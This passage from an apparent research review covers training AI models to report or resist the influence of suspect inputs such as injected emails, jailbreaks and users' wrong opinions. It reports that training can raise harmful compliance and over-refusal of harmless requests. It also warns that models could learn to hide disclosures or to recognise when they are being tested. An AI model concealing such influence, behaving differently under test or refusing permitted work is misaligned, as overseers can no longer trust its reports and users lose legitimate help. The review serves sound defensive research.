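The model can *ask the user* about things a rerun can't reveal, such as whether they wanted it to follow the email's instructions. These questions should be rare, because users will soon stop reading warnings that are right 6% of the time.

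The model can *hold back the action*. This is the safest response to a suspicious payment, but false alarms are a serious drawback. In the tests of AttriGuard described earlier, the user never got the intended result when the defence blocked an authorised action.

The options work better together. The software could hold a consequential action for the few seconds it takes to rerun the model without the suspect line. If the model still takes the action, the software would release it; otherwise, it would ask the user. With the error rates above, the user would get about 125 questions per 10,000 inputs, two-thirds of them about a real influence. There would be fewer if the software asked only about actions such as payments and messages. For ordinary answers, the assistant could show the user the answer it would have given without the input.

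### Stability under further training

Each new round of training can change how often inputs influence a model, how accurately the model reports that influence, or both. Africa and Mani (2026) describe an example of a training side effect in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained models to behave more consistently, then tested them on harmful requests, which the training did not target. The average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Operators should therefore repeat the tests of a model's warnings after every update and retrain any probe that reads its activations.

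More troublingly, Zhou and colleagues warn that the labels used to teach a model to disclose influence could also teach it to hide it. Somebody could do this deliberately, but it might also happen by accident. Suppose users give lower ratings to replies with warnings, or a developer penalises every reply in which the model discloses that an email influenced it. The model can avoid the penalty by resisting the email or by omitting the disclosure. Training rewards both equally, and omitting the disclosure may be easier to learn.

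If a model gives fewer warnings after training, it may have become more resistant to suspect inputs or learned to hide their influence. A developer who counts only warnings would see the same improvement in both cases. Removal tests, which check whether a reply changes when the input is taken out, can distinguish them. For example, suppose 100 replies in a test set depend on a suspect input before training and the model reports 86 of them, but after training it reports only 40. If removal shows that just 46 replies now depend on the input, the model has become more resistant and its reports are about as accurate as before. If 100 replies still depend on it, the model has learned to hide the influence.

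This suggests keeping the reports separate from rewards for other behaviour. OpenAI does this by rewarding a model's confessions only for honesty. A separate reporting copy, like the one Li and colleagues trained, goes further, because rewards for the assistant's replies don't directly train the copy that writes the reports. Developers should also keep some removal tests out of training, so that a model can't learn to be accurate only on the cases they check.

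Li and colleagues worry that models which understand their own workings better may also be better at deception, for example by recognising when they are being tested. They also fear that accurate-sounding reports will make people trust models too much. There is little evidence yet on how serious either risk is. None of the self-report experiments described earlier followed a model through the kind of long, mixed training that commercial assistants receive.

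### Training models to resist instead

If an input should not affect a model, developers could train the model to ignore it rather than report it. *Consistency training* does this by teaching a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. *Position* (2026) writes the goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, x is a question and g adds something irrelevant to it, such as the user's preferred answer.

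*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training. The output version takes the model's answer to a clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a cue, such as a jailbreak or a user's wrong opinion. The activation version trains the model so that its activations on the prompt with the cue match those on the clean prompt, at every layer and at the final tokens that both prompts share.

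On one set of jailbreaks, output training cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful. Averaged over two sets of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after output training and 88.3% after activation training, which stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Both methods reduced agreement with users' wrong answers about equally.

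Han and colleagues improved on the output version by letting the model learn from its own current replies. The model being trained, the student, replies to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then scores the same reply as if it had seen the clean prompt. For each token y_t, the training tries to reduce

δ_t = ln p_student(y_t | earlier tokens, prompt with cue) − ln p_teacher(y_t | earlier tokens, clean prompt)

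At the start of training, when the student and teacher are identical, the sum of δ_t over the reply equals the cue's leave-one-out score. The method therefore trains directly against measured influence.

Across three models, this lowered the rate at which they adopted users' wrong answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method lowered it to 11.2%. It also resisted about 99% of attacks from the trained attacker described above. For the older method, the paper reports 87% in one place as the share of these attacks it resisted and in another as the share that succeeded. The older method also lowered one model's score on a maths test by 28 points, and the new one largely avoided such losses. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the idea to attention weights and to more kinds of attack, such as planting the opening words of the model's reply.

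Consistency training can also make a model worse, because the model supplies its own target answers. Africa and Mani tested seven methods on open models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Activation training reduced cheating on tasks by 55 percentage points, but raised agreement with users' wrong answers by 19 points in models that already had this habit. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of 174 runs reduced such agreement. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with earlier results to their models often giving sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, which the training then reinforced. Methods that generate new training answers raised such agreement by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama, but by close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions.

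A more basic limit is that consistency training suits inputs that should have no influence, such as a meaningless string that makes a model give harmful replies, while most inputs, including emails and users' corrections, should have some. In both main studies, the training pairs for sycophancy used only wrong suggestions, so a model could learn to discount whatever users say. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

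Training a model to report influence avoids that problem, because the report doesn't change the answer and someone else can judge whether the influence was warranted. But reporting an influence doesn't prevent the harm it causes. CREDIT hardly changed how often wrong suggestions misled Qwen3-8B. Consistency training protects even users who never read a warning, but they have no way to tell from the response when it has failed.

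Consistency training could cover cues that should never matter, and reports could cover cues that sometimes should. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining reports with training against sycophancy. Li and colleagues propose training a model's behaviour to match its explanation. A model that wrongly claimed to have ignored a suggestion would then learn to ignore it.

Combining consistency training with trained reports has drawbacks that the studies have not measured. If consistency training halved the share of influential inputs from 1% to 0.5%, and the error rates of the reports stayed the same, the share of correct warnings would fall from 6% to 3%. Activation training might also make the remaining failures harder to detect, because it removes the differences in activations that a probe, or the model itself, could use to notice the cue. In one experiment on Gemma 3 4B, output training pushed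 the activations for prompts with and without the cue further apart. A developer who wants both should probably start with output training, then measure influence again on the resulting model and use the new labels to train its reports.
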